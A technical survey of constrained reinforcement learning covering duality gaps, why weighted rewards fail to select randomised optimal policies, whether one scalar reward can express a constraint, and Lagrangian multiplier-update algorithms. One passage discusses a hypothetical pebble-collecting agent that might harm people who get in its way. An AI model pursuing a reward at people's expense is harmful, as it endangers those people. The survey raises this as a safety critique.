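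Paternain and colleagues state the formula for ordinary discounted returns, but their lemma on occupancy measures supports it only for returns multiplied by 1 − γ, which are averages per step. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the ideal policy earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100. A network with a 0.0005 chance per step of entering a state where it earns nothing from then on has ε = 0.001 and loses about 4.7, but the formula as stated would allow a loss of only 0.1. On the per-step scale, the loss is 0.047, which is within that limit.

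Paternain and colleagues conclude that there is "almost no price to pay" for using a network, but this requires ε to be much smaller than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001, rewards of at most 1 and multipliers that add up to 2, the bound allows a loss of 0.3 per step, or 30% of the largest possible reward.

They also acknowledge that most networks in use are not flexible enough, because these networks output only a distribution's mean and sometimes its variance. Suppose the shop's action were a setting on a dial that runs from discounted bestsellers (policy A) to the store's own brands (policy C). A network that draws the setting from a bell curve can't alternate between the two ends without often landing in the middle, on policy B.

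In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal by either a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer route over a safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the inner problem exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. Coarsening the representation by merging neighbouring squares into larger blocks widened the gap, and with the coarsest blocks the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

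### Constraints on the worst case

The concavity proof relies on averaging, so it can fail for criteria that aren't averages. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) reuses the bound for networks in problems with risk-averse constraints, but needs an extra assumption to rule out a gap in the first place.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that don't know the exact transition probabilities and must meet their required minimums under the worst model in a given set. It gives an example with two states and two actions in which the duality gap is strictly positive, even though the agent may randomise its actions at every step.

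The standard proof fails here because the stationary policy that averages two others depends on the transition probabilities, so one policy may not produce the right average under every model. Choosing between the two policies at random at the start of each episode avoids this problem if the worst model can't depend on the choice. Under each model, the mixture's return is the average of the two policies' returns, so its worst case is at least the average of their worst cases, and P is concave again. Ma and colleagues note that others have proved zero duality gap for a different class of policies from the one in their example.

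### Zero gap without a policy

Even with no gap, solving the dual problem gives the shop two numbers, a revenue of 84 and a multiplier of 2. It still needs a policy. The natural next step is to fix λ at 2 and train an agent on revenue + 2 × margin, but A and C tie at this weight, and so does every mixture of them:

| Policy | Lagrangian at λ = 2 | Margin | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 10 | 100 |
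| 60% A, 40% C | 84 | 18 | 84 |
| 50% A, 50% C | 84 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 84 | 30 | 60 |

A standard solver returns a deterministic policy, in this case A or C. Policy A falls below the floor, and policy C earns 24 less than the best mixture. Both are correct solutions to the problem the solver was given, because both maximise its reward.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls this mistake the scalarization fallacy, the belief that once we know the optimal multipliers, we can merge the rewards and solve an ordinary MDP. The paper mentions an exception for thresholds close to the highest or lowest achievable value. In the shop, this exception applies at floors of 10 and 30, where A and C respectively are optimal. It also nearly applies in the two-bridge experiment, because an agent that must avoid the unsafe bridge 99% of the time loses little by always avoiding it.

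Every optimal policy π\* is among the policies tied for the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ\*. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) state this as a proposition in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and it follows from the zero duality gap. Since π\* is feasible, its Lagrangian at λ\* is at least V₀(π\*) = P\*. No policy's Lagrangian at λ\* can exceed d(λ\*), which also equals P\*, so π\* is one of the maximisers.

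If all of a CMDP's optimal policies need to randomise, at least two policies must tie for the maximum merged reward. The merged reward defines an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. That policy can't be optimal for the CMDP, so it must tie with a randomised policy that is.

The right policy must also be feasible, and its slack must be zero if the multiplier is positive. For the shop, this policy is easy to find once we have both A and C, because a margin of exactly 18 requires using C in 40% of sessions. But a single training run returns only one of them. With more constraints, more policies can tie, and finding the right proportions becomes a separate problem.

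*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each move with probability 1/3, Alice wins nothing on average whatever she does. Her strategies still aren't equally good, because Bob could switch to paper if she always played rock. The shop's multiplier can change in the same way. For C, which has margin to spare, the minimising λ drops to 0 and the Lagrangian falls from 84 to 60. For A, λ rises without limit. Only the 60/40 mixture, which meets the limit exactly, stays at 84 whatever λ is. Game theorists call such a pair of policy and multiplier a saddle point.

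The tie also puts a kink in the dual function at λ = 2, where its slope jumps from −8 to 12. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, remove such kinks by adding an entropy bonus, so that each multiplier has only one maximiser.

### Two small examples

The same thing happens in the two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. With γ = 0, a floor of zero and a 0.75 probability of starting on the left, the best policy moves right with probability 1/3 and has a return of 0.5.

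Under the merged reward r₀ + λr₁, moving right pays 1 − λ and staying on the left pays nothing. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves, and its return from r₁ is −0.5, which breaks the floor. If λ is above 1, it never moves, and its return from r₀ is only 0.25. The dual function is

d(λ) = 0.75 × max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.25 × (1 + λ)

The minimum is 0.5, at λ = 1, so there is no duality gap. But at λ = 1 moving and staying give the same merged reward, so every policy maximises it, and the merged reward does not favour moving one time in three.

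Ding and colleagues change the numbers to show that the example doesn't depend on ignoring the future. With γ = 0.25 and a probability of 7/9 of starting on the left, the only optimal policy moves or stays with equal probability, and the tie occurs at λ = 2.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with two constraints, which they call the monitoring problem. An agent moves among three locations, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or go back to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁, at least a third in R₂, and as much as possible in R₀. Returns are long-run averages per step. A policy that chooses between its two options with equal probability in every location spends a third of its time in each, which is optimal.

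The merged reward is 1 for a step in R₀, λ₁ for a step in R₁ and λ₂ for a step in R₂, apart from a constant. The agent's behaviour depends on the multipliers:

- If both are below 1, it spends half its time in R₀, the most the rules allow. R₁ and R₂ together need two thirds of the time and get only half.
- If at least one is above 1, the agent settles permanently in the location with the highest multiplier and spends no time in R₀.
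- If one equals 1 and the other is lower, it neglects the location with the lower multiplier.
- If both equal 1, every step pays the same, so every policy is optimal.

The optimal policy maximises the merged reward only in the last case, and in that case a policy that never visits R₂ also maximises it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that no fixed combination of these rewards can ensure that the agent learns to meet the requirements.

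The dual problem still gives the correct optimal value. With both multipliers at 1, the Lagrangian is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for every policy, which is the largest achievable share of time in R₀. The multipliers also give the correct rate at which tightening a constraint lowers the optimal value, since each extra percentage point of time required in R₁ takes one percentage point from R₀.

In this example, an agent with memory can repeat the sequence R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ and meet both requirements without randomising. A deterministic policy that looks only at the current location can't meet both, because in the long run it visits at most one of R₁ and R₂. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' remedy provides a kind of memory by giving the agent the current multipliers as an input and continuing to update them after training.

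### Claims about Lagrangian methods

Zero gap alone does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best policy, as the shop example shows, but applied papers sometimes assume it does. *A Constrained RL Approach for Cost-Efficient Delivery of Latency-Sensitive Applications* (2026) describes zero gap as "enabling the dual subgradient algorithm to find the optimal policy". *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) infers convergence to the optimal solution from a gap close to zero.

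Paternain and colleagues encouraged this reading by stating in their abstract that such algorithms converge to the optimal solution. However, their convergence theorem bounds the value of the dual function, which can come close to 84 during a run while the current policy is A or C. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, written by the same four researchers two years later, explains that the optimal multipliers may give no information about the optimal policy.

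If the shop can use only single policies, a plain Lagrangian algorithm that solves each inner problem exactly returns A or C at every floor and never B. It may return B if training stops early or gets stuck, but the relaxation gives no reason to expect this. This contradicts the common claim that Lagrangian methods reach trade-offs that a weighted sum misses on non-convex fronts. Prytula's chapter makes a version of that claim. It correctly credits the epsilon-constraint method with finding unsupported points, then proposes to trace the front by training a policy for each floor with a Lagrangian algorithm. But the epsilon-constraint theorem applies to exact solutions of the constrained problem.

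If the shop may randomise, the claim doesn't apply, because the achievable set is convex and has no unsupported points. The floor still identifies one point on the flat face between A and C, the 60/40 mixture, whereas a fixed weight of 2 leaves the whole face tied. To reach that point, the algorithm has to combine the tied policies in the right proportions.

Paternain and colleagues write that constrained and weighted problems trace the same Pareto front, while Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that constrained learning can solve problems that weighted rewards cannot. The distinction between returns and policies also reconciles these claims. With randomised policies, every point on the front maximises some weighted sum of returns, but other policies may maximise the same sum, so the weights may not single out the policy the designer needs.

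These results do not apply to every Lagrangian method. An augmented Lagrangian, for example, adds a squared penalty for missing the floor, so its objective is no longer a weighted sum of returns, and B can maximise it.

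## Whether any single reward function can encode a constraint

The weighted sums in the earlier sections combine the two rewards the shop already has, revenue and margin. A designer could also invent a new reward, such as one with a bonus for certain products or a penalty for deep discounts. If such a reward ranked policies exactly as the margin floor does, the shop could train on it with any standard algorithm.

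The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, meaning one number per step. It implies that a single reward function can encode a constraint.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which a reward function can express a goal. It defines a goal as preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. In a given environment, each policy produces one lottery, so these preferences also rank policies.

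Four of the conditions come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. For any lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: a person either prefers one of X and Y or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery Z, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them comes first.
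- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Preferences satisfy all four exactly when some utility function u ranks every lottery by its expected utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in u at that step, but this change may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, needs a fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. Utility then has the familiar form of a reward plus a discounted future:

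u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The fifth axiom fails if, for instance, an agent should take opposite actions in two successive states. The better second action depends on the first, so some first steps reverse the preference between second actions instead of shrinking it. Storing the first action in the state solves this. A failure of independence is more serious, because then no utility function can represent the preferences, even one that uses the whole history.

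### A floor on the average breaks independence

Suppose the shop's owners prefer any policy that meets the margin floor of 18 to any that misses it, and prefer higher revenue among policies that meet it. They therefore prefer C, with a revenue of 60 and a margin of 30, to A, whose margin of 10 misses the floor.

The owners prefer C to A, so independence requires them to prefer an equal mix of C with itself, which is just C, to an equal mix of A and C. But the mix of A and C has an expected revenue of 80 and an expected margin of 20, which meets the floor, and the owners prefer it to C.

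The same numbers show that no scalar reward can encode the constraint. For any reward, let u(A) and u(C) be the expected totals for A and C. The even mixture gets (u(A) + u(C))/2, so if C scores higher than A, the mixture scores lower than C. This holds for rewards unrelated to revenue or margin, and for rewards that depend on the session's full history.

Continuity fails as well. The owners prefer B to C and C to A, so continuity requires some mixture of A and B to be exactly as good as C. But a mixture with at least 80% B meets the floor and earns at least 75, which beats C's 60, and any mixture with less B misses the floor and ranks below C. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both failures in a small environment with two actions. Their continuity example mistakenly treats as infeasible a history that meets the constraint in their own table, but continuity still fails in the shop example.

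People disagree about what this implies. Bowling and colleagues treat the axioms as part of what it means to have a goal, so in their view a CMDP doesn't always express one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* treats constraints as a natural way to state real problems, such as limiting the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, and concludes that the hypothesis is too narrow.

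The case for independence is strongest when only one of the possible outcomes will happen. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should still prefer it when a coin toss might bring chocolate instead, because they will never get both the chocolate and the fruit. The shop's sessions, however, all count toward the same annual accounts. Suppose the floor comes from a bank that checks the average margin over a year of 10,000 sessions. If the shop tosses a fair coin before every session to choose between A and C, the year's average will almost certainly be within 0.5 of 20. If it tosses one coin in January and follows the result all year, it has a 50% chance of averaging 10 and breaking the loan agreement.

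Both plans have an expected margin of 20, so they are equally good under the CMDP, though not to the bank. Treating the whole year as the outcome removes the conflict with independence. The owners can then value a year by its revenue, minus a large penalty if the average margin was below 18. This is an ordinary utility function, but an agent needs the running total in its state to act on it properly. The penalty would also lead the shop to aim for an average margin slightly above 18, because the 60/40 mixture of A and C would miss the bank's target in about half of all years.

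### Ranking every policy or only the best one

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related result without axioms about lotteries. They fix the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor. A multi-objective task is any rule that ranks all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, by their expected returns under the original rewards. A Markov reward expresses the task if it ranks the policies in the same order. If any Markov reward does so, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too, possibly with negative weights.

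The proof uses the fact that expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure. Suppose a new reward expresses a task that depends only on revenue and margin. Two policies with the same revenue and margin must then have the same return under the new reward. Because that return is also linear in the occupancy measure, it must be a weighted sum of revenue and margin, plus a constant, on the set of achievable occupancy measures. Choosing weights for revenue and margin can therefore express any such task that a new reward can.

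Skalse and Abate apply this to a rule that ranks policies by the constrained return until they reach the floor, and by the main return after that. A Markov reward can express this rule only if every policy meets the floor, no policy exceeds it, or the two rewards already rank all policies identically. In the shop, a Markov reward can therefore express the rule only if the floor is 10 or lower, or 30 or higher.

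Matching the whole ranking is a demanding standard. Skalse and Abate defend it by arguing that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. A reward function can encode much more if only the best policy matters. In an appendix, they note that a reward of 0 for the actions a deterministic policy takes and −1 for all others makes that policy optimal. A reward of 0 for B and −1 for A and C therefore selects B, which no weighted sum of revenue and margin with positive weights can do.

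But the designer has to know that B is the answer before writing this reward. If the shop's products change and a different policy becomes the best one above the floor, the reward will still select B.

This method also doesn't work for policies that need to randomise. Under any Markov reward, each state has a set of optimal actions, and every policy that uses only those actions is optimal. A reward that makes the 60/40 mixture optimal must therefore make A and C optimal too, so invented rewards can't avoid the ties that occur at the optimal multiplier. Skalse and Abate give another example, an agent that should always go in the same direction, either left or right. If always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is any combination of the two.

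Constraints can express some of these tasks. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards, each with a minimum threshold, can separate any chosen set of deterministic policies from the rest. With enough of these thresholds, a designer could therefore accept "always left" and "always right" while excluding the deterministic policies that change direction.

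### Lexicographic rewards

A designer who wants to give safety absolute priority can drop the continuity axiom and keep the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Hausner (1954) proved that these preferences correspond to a list of utilities in order of priority. The lottery with the higher first expected utility ranks higher, and each later utility matters only if all the earlier ones are tied. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extend this to sequential decisions in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* and call the result a lexicographic MDP.

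Their main example has an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Suppose X and Y are both safe and X is better than Y. Continuity requires some mixture of X and the disaster to be exactly as good as Y. No such mixture exists, because a mixture is worse than Y if the disaster has any chance of happening and better than Y if it has none. Two utilities are enough to describe these preferences: the probability of avoiding the disaster, and an ordinary expected reward to settle ties.

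Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic MDP with finitely many states and actions, like an ordinary MDP, has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. A CMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy and no policy that is optimal from every starting state, as in the two-state example. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to independence, which lexicographic MDPs satisfy and CMDPs violate.

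The proof assumes that every utility in the list is discounted, but the probability of disaster in the safety example is not. This doesn't matter for episodes of fixed length, because the agent can work backwards from the last step, choosing the lexicographically best action at each step.

A lexicographic reward doesn't automatically include a floor. If the shop puts margin first and revenue second, it chooses C, which has the highest margin, wherever the floor is set. To include the floor, the shop can first minimise each session's shortfall below 18 and then maximise revenue. The shortfall is 8 for A and zero for B and C, so the shop chooses B, which has more revenue than C. Any mixture that includes A has a positive expected shortfall, so it ranks below B. This ordering expresses the stricter requirement that every session reach 18. A lexicographic reward still can't express a floor on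 the average, because such a floor violates independence.

An ordinary penalty can also select B. If the reward is revenue minus 4 times the shortfall, A scores 68, B 75 and C 60. But when revenue doubles in December, A scores 168 and B 150, so the same penalty selects A. The lexicographic reward selects B in both months. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. They use lexicographic rewards to state a goal that holds in any environment.

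Shakerinava and colleagues also compare the methods on a path-planning problem in which the shortest route to a target crosses an unsafe region. A penalty, or a limit that allows some time in the region, produces a route that cuts through part of it. Lexicographic optimisation and a constraint with a limit of zero both produce a route that avoids the region entirely.

Absolute priority is a problem because it makes tiny differences decisive. If one route is safer than another by one chance in a billion, the agent must take the safer route, however much reward it gives up. Where every action carries some estimated risk, exact ties are rare, so the second reward would hardly ever affect the agent's choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only problems where nobody would trade one objective against the other, and that such problems may be less common in practice.

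### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Researchers have also disagreed about whether a single reward is adequate for building general artificial intelligence. *Reward is enough* (2021), by four DeepMind researchers including Silver, Singh and Sutton, proposes that intelligence and its related abilities can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. One example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to learn to navigate, use tools, persuade people to help and build a company.

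Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis, which concerns the abilities an agent develops while pursuing a reward, from the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can express. But they also write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise.

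Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, disagree, partly for safety reasons. Three of them, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, see the pebble collector as a warning because nothing in its reward discourages it from harming people who get in the way, and greater ability would make it more dangerous. They want agents to receive separate rewards for safety, legality and other concerns, along with a rule for combining them.

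They give reasons for not combining the rewards in advance. In some environments, no weights lead to the best compromise. A score based on a threshold may be known only at the end of an episode, which leaves the agent without feedback until then. If people's preferences change, an agent trained on a single combined reward has to learn a new policy, while an agent that has learned each return separately can adjust much faster.

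The first reason is strongest for deterministic policies. When the agent may randomise, weights can reach the whole front, although they can't reliably select a mixture. The second is a practical difficulty, because agents can still learn from delayed rewards, but more slowly. The third doesn't depend on convexity or the axioms, and it applies directly to the shop, where separate estimates of revenue and margin are still useful if the bank changes the floor.

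Silver and colleagues anticipate part of the objection, arguing that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would also solve its special cases. Their critics reply that a single reward is itself the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. Silver and colleagues also point out that people can supply the reward by judging the agent's behaviour instead of writing a formula for what they want. That makes complicated goals easier to convey, but Skalse and Abate note that most algorithms for learning rewards from people fit a scalar Markov reward. Such a model can't exactly capture the preferences of someone who wants to keep the average at or above a minimum.

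Skalse and Abate also prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces the standard risk-averse utilities across all possible histories. This is compatible with the claim about risk-averse utilities because Silver and colleagues allow the environment, which issues the reward, to depend on the whole history. A reward that depends on history can represent a risk-averse utility, which assigns a value to each episode, but not a floor on the average, which no value assigned to single episodes can represent.

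Separate rewards don't make an agent safe by themselves, because a designer who overlooks an important objective will leave it out of a list of rewards just as easily as out of a sum. The theorems about constraints are relevant to whether designers who have a limit in mind should give a highly intelligent agent a single reward. They don't affect Silver and colleagues' central hypothesis, because an agent might become highly intelligent by pursuing a reward that expresses its designers' wishes badly.

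### How much an inexact reward loses

All these theorems concern exact representation. Skalse and Abate leave open how much performance a designer might lose by using a scalar reward as an approximation, but we can calculate the loss for the shop. Every Markov reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so a designer who invents a reward can guarantee no more than the best deterministic policy that meets the floor. At a floor of 11, that policy is B, which earns 75 while the best mixture earns 98, a loss of 23%. At a floor of 18, it is still B, which earns 11% less than the best mixture. At a floor of 29, it is C, which earns 60 instead of 62, or 3% less.

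The loss can be larger. In the two-state example with γ = 0 and a floor of zero, suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.51. The best randomised policy that meets the floor earns 0.98, while the only deterministic policy that meets it earns 0.49, the lowest return of any policy. Always moving right earns 1 and misses the floor by only 0.02, so the plain reward r₀ works well if the designer can accept that shortfall. Otherwise, any reward that reliably produces a feasible policy yields only half the return of the best randomised one.

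The theorems also don't rule out objectives that aren't strictly rewards. The entropy bonus described earlier depends on the policy's own probabilities, so Skalse and Abate's result doesn't cover it. With a suitable weight, the bonus brought the shop's revenue to within 1% of the best mixture's.

Finally, the theorems apply to a fixed reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* rejects the reward hypothesis as a literal claim about all problems. It still recommends that researchers focus on single-reward problems, because gradient-based methods for these problems can also solve a CMDP if the algorithm keeps changing the weights during learning.

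## Algorithms that adjust the multipliers during training

A Lagrangian algorithm has to find the policy and the multiplier together, because the designer knows neither in advance. The usual method starts with a multiplier of zero, or some other guess, and repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy on the merged reward, revenue + λ × margin.
2. Estimate the policy's margin by averaging over a batch of episodes.
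3. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(floor − margin)).

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier moves. λ rises when the margin is below the floor, so the next policy puts more weight on margin, and falls when the margin is above it. The method is called primal-dual because the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable. If the agent finds the best policy for each λ, the third step moves λ downhill on the dual function, because the slope of that function is the policy's slack.

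Ramirez and colleagues point out that training with a fixed weight is the special case η = 0. They also note that when a multiplier never stops growing, the constraint is often impossible to satisfy. With a floor of 35, for example, even C falls short by 5, so λ grows by at least 5η every round.

### A cycle in the shop

Suppose the shop solves the first step exactly, with a floor of 18, η = 0.1 and a starting multiplier of 1.7. As before, A is best for any λ below 2 and C for any λ above 2:

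| Round | λ | Best policy | Margin | Revenue | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | A | 10 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | C | 30 | 60 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | A | 10 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | C | 30 | 60 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | A | 10 | 100 | 1.7 |

After five rounds the multiplier is back at 1.7 and the sequence repeats. Over the cycle, the average margin is 18 and the average revenue is 84, the same as for the best mixture of A and C. But each round uses only A or only C.

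A smaller step size doesn't stop the shop from switching between A and C, even when η = 0.001 and the multiplier ends up within 0.012 of its optimal value of 2.

### Average and last iterates

An iterate is the loop's policy or multiplier in a given round. An algorithm has average-iterate convergence if the average of its iterates over all rounds approaches a solution, and last-iterate convergence if the iterates themselves do. The shop's loop keeps the average margin at the floor but does not have last-iterate convergence.

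The update rule explains why the average margin comes out right. Each round raises λ by at least η times the shortfall (floor minus margin), so over K rounds the average shortfall is at most

(final λ − starting λ) / (ηK)

In the shop, λ stays between 0.8 and 2.8, so this bound shrinks to zero as K grows.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average of the main reward is also within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible gap between a constrained reward and its requirement in one step. If each session counts as a step, B is 12 in the shop, so the theorem guarantees an average revenue of at least 84 − 7.2 = 76.8.

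To see where the bound comes from, let g be the shortfall in some round. The policy maximises the Lagrangian, so its revenue minus λg equals d(λ), which is at least the constrained optimum P\*. Its revenue is therefore at least P\* + λg. Squaring the update gives

(next λ)² ≤ λ² + 2ηλg + η²g²

so λg is at least half the change in λ² divided by η, minus ηg²/2. When we average over many rounds, the changes in λ² cancel except for the first and last values, whose contribution fades. What remains is a loss of at most ηB²/2.

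To use the average, the shop can store the policies from all five rounds and pick one at random for each session. But storing many large networks is awkward, and Moskovitz and colleagues note that averaging the networks' parameters doesn't work as a substitute. People often deploy the last policy instead, so the result depends on when training stopped.

Averaging learning curves over several training runs can hide oscillations in an agent's behavior. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged agent to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The average curve looked stable, but within a single run the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

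### A slower multiplier

One remedy is to change the multiplier much more slowly than the policy. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) updates the critic, a network that predicts the merged return, fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. The step sizes shrink over time, as does the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's, so λ hardly changes while the policy adapts to it.

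Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a fixed point. This point is feasible if training can't get stuck at an infeasible policy, which they express as a condition on the local minima of the constraint cost. In their example, a robot with a limit on average torque meets the condition if training can always reach a policy that applies no torque.

Tessler and colleagues describe the slow loop as raising λ until the policy satisfies the constraint. In the shop, the loop would stop at C, which is feasible but poor. Proofs for two-speed methods also normally assume that the policy reached by the fast loop changes smoothly with λ. The shop's best policy jumps from A to C at λ = 2, so a slower multiplier only makes the shop stay with each policy longer before switching.

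Ding and colleagues also object on practical grounds that guarantees about the limit of infinite training don't limit how much a finite run can oscillate, and that methods that update the policy and the multipliers at different speeds are hard to tune.

### The multiplier as a controller

Most training algorithms take small gradient steps in each round instead of solving for the best policy. These steps make the cycle smoother and give the designer a way to damp it.

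Suppose the shop adjusts q, the probability of playing C, with revenue 100 − 40q and margin 10 + 20q as before. The gradient of the merged return is then 20(λ − 2). With a step size of 0.01 for both the policy and the multiplier, each round makes these updates in turn:

λ ← λ + 0.01(8 − 20q)

q ← q + 0.2(λ − 2)

If training starts at λ = 2 and q = 0.1, the margin is initially 12. The shortfall raises λ, and q rises in response. By the time q reaches the right value of 0.4, λ is well above 2, so q keeps rising to about 0.7. The margin continues to oscillate between about 12 and 24, with a period of 31 rounds.

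Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control theory. In the plain update, λ is η times the sum of all past shortfalls, which engineers call integral control. An integral controller reacts late because the sum keeps growing while any shortfall remains, even one that is shrinking fast.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed PID Lagrangian methods in 2020 to reduce the resulting oscillations. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, and the rule adds two terms to the sum:

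λ = max(0, K_I × accumulated shortfall + K_P × current shortfall + K_D × rate of change of the shortfall)

In the example, we can leave out the derivative term and set K_P to 0.1. Each round then changes λ by 0.01 times the shortfall plus 0.1 times the latest change in the shortfall. As the margin approaches the floor, the second term is negative and slows the rise in λ. With this damping, the margin climbs from 12 towards 18 without overshooting and is within 0.2 of 18 after 30 rounds.

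No controller can work if the shop solves for the best policy exactly, because the solver still returns A or C at every multiplier except 2.

PID control also has three coefficients to tune, and Zhang and colleagues report that good values for one task often fail on another. Their own controller adds a target that changes gradually. If training starts with A, the target margin might follow 18 − 8(1 + ct)e^(−ct), which starts at 10, reaches 12.1 at ct = 1 and 16.4 at ct = 3, and levels off at 18. This avoids abrupt early corrections but deliberately tolerates violations at the start. The controller also keeps a running estimate of how factors other than the multiplier, such as noise and changes in the policy, affect the constrained return, so that it can compensate for them.

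In one simulated driving task, the share of violations during training was 62% with PID control and 42% with the new controller. The supporting theory treats the multiplier as a force acting on the cost in a simplified equation of motion, so it concerns stability and doesn't show that the agent finds the best feasible policy.

In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate a new multiplier from each batch of episodes instead of adjusting the old one. For a fixed policy, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian jumps from zero to the largest value allowed as soon as the policy misses the floor. Adding a term λ²/(2β) makes λ rise gradually instead, as β times the shortfall. But λ would then stay at 2 only if the shop always fell short of the floor by 2/β.

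SDLA adds a second cost estimate that gives more weight to episodes with high merged returns. This lets the penalty start before the average cost reaches its limit. The two corrections cancel exactly at only one value of β, which depends on the optimal multiplier and so isn't known beforehand. At other values, the method can settle on a policy that is too cautious or slightly infeasible. The convergence proof covers finite MDPs with an entropy bonus, and requires the policy and the multiplier to react weakly enough to each other.

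### Regularised and optimistic updates

Ding and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for two methods that update the policy and the multiplier at the same speed. The first adds a regularisation term to the Lagrangian:

τ × (entropy of the policy + λ²/2)

The entropy bonus again keeps the best policy from jumping when λ passes 2, and the λ² term penalizes large multipliers. With both terms, the problem has a single saddle point, and the updates approach it instead of circling it.

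This saddle point differs slightly from the solution of the original problem. In the shop with τ = 0.1, the policy plays C 39% of the time, which gives a margin of 17.8, 0.2 below the floor of 18. This shortfall equals τλ, because the λ² term pushes λ toward zero and a positive shortfall is needed to keep it at 2. The shop can compensate by training with a floor of 18.2. Ding and colleagues show more generally that a suitably stricter constraint can remove the violation from the last policy.

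The second method, optimistic gradients, updates both the policy and the multiplier using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In a plain update, the gradient can point at right angles to the direction of the solution, so the iterates circle it or spiral outwards. The correction steers them towards the solution. The error eventually shrinks by a roughly constant, problem-dependent factor each round, and there is no regularisation to bias the result. Moskovitz and colleagues developed ReLOAD from the same idea and also used it to train neural networks.

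Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only one of the two updates optimistic isn't enough for some problems. This seems to conflict with the PID example, where an ordinary policy step converged once the multiplier had a proportional term, which has the same form as an optimistic correction. But their result assumes that the correction's coefficient equals the step size and that both updates happen at once, whereas the example used a coefficient ten times the step size and made the updates in turn.

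### Safety margins that shrink over time

Convergence of the last policy doesn't limit how much harm the agent does while learning. In the shop's cycle, A falls short by 8 in three rounds out of five. After 1,000 rounds these shortfalls add up to 4,800, although the average margin is 18. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, call this total the strong violation, because a surplus in one episode can't cancel a shortfall in another. They argue it is the right measure for an automated anaesthetic, where a few severe errors can do irreversible harm.

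The FlexDOME algorithm combines regularisation with a safety margin. In episode t, it trains with a floor of θ + εₜ. The margin εₜ and the strength of the regularisation both fall roughly in proportion to t^(−1/6).

The proof adds up everything that could push a policy below the true floor in episode t: the distance from the regularised saddle point, errors in estimating the MDP, and the bias from regularisation (τλ in the shop example). Each of these shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/6), apart from logarithmic factors. The safety margin exceeds their sum from some episode onwards, so the bound on the violation is zero after that. Earlier work with safety margins let a later surplus make up for an earlier shortfall, which is not allowed under the strong measure.

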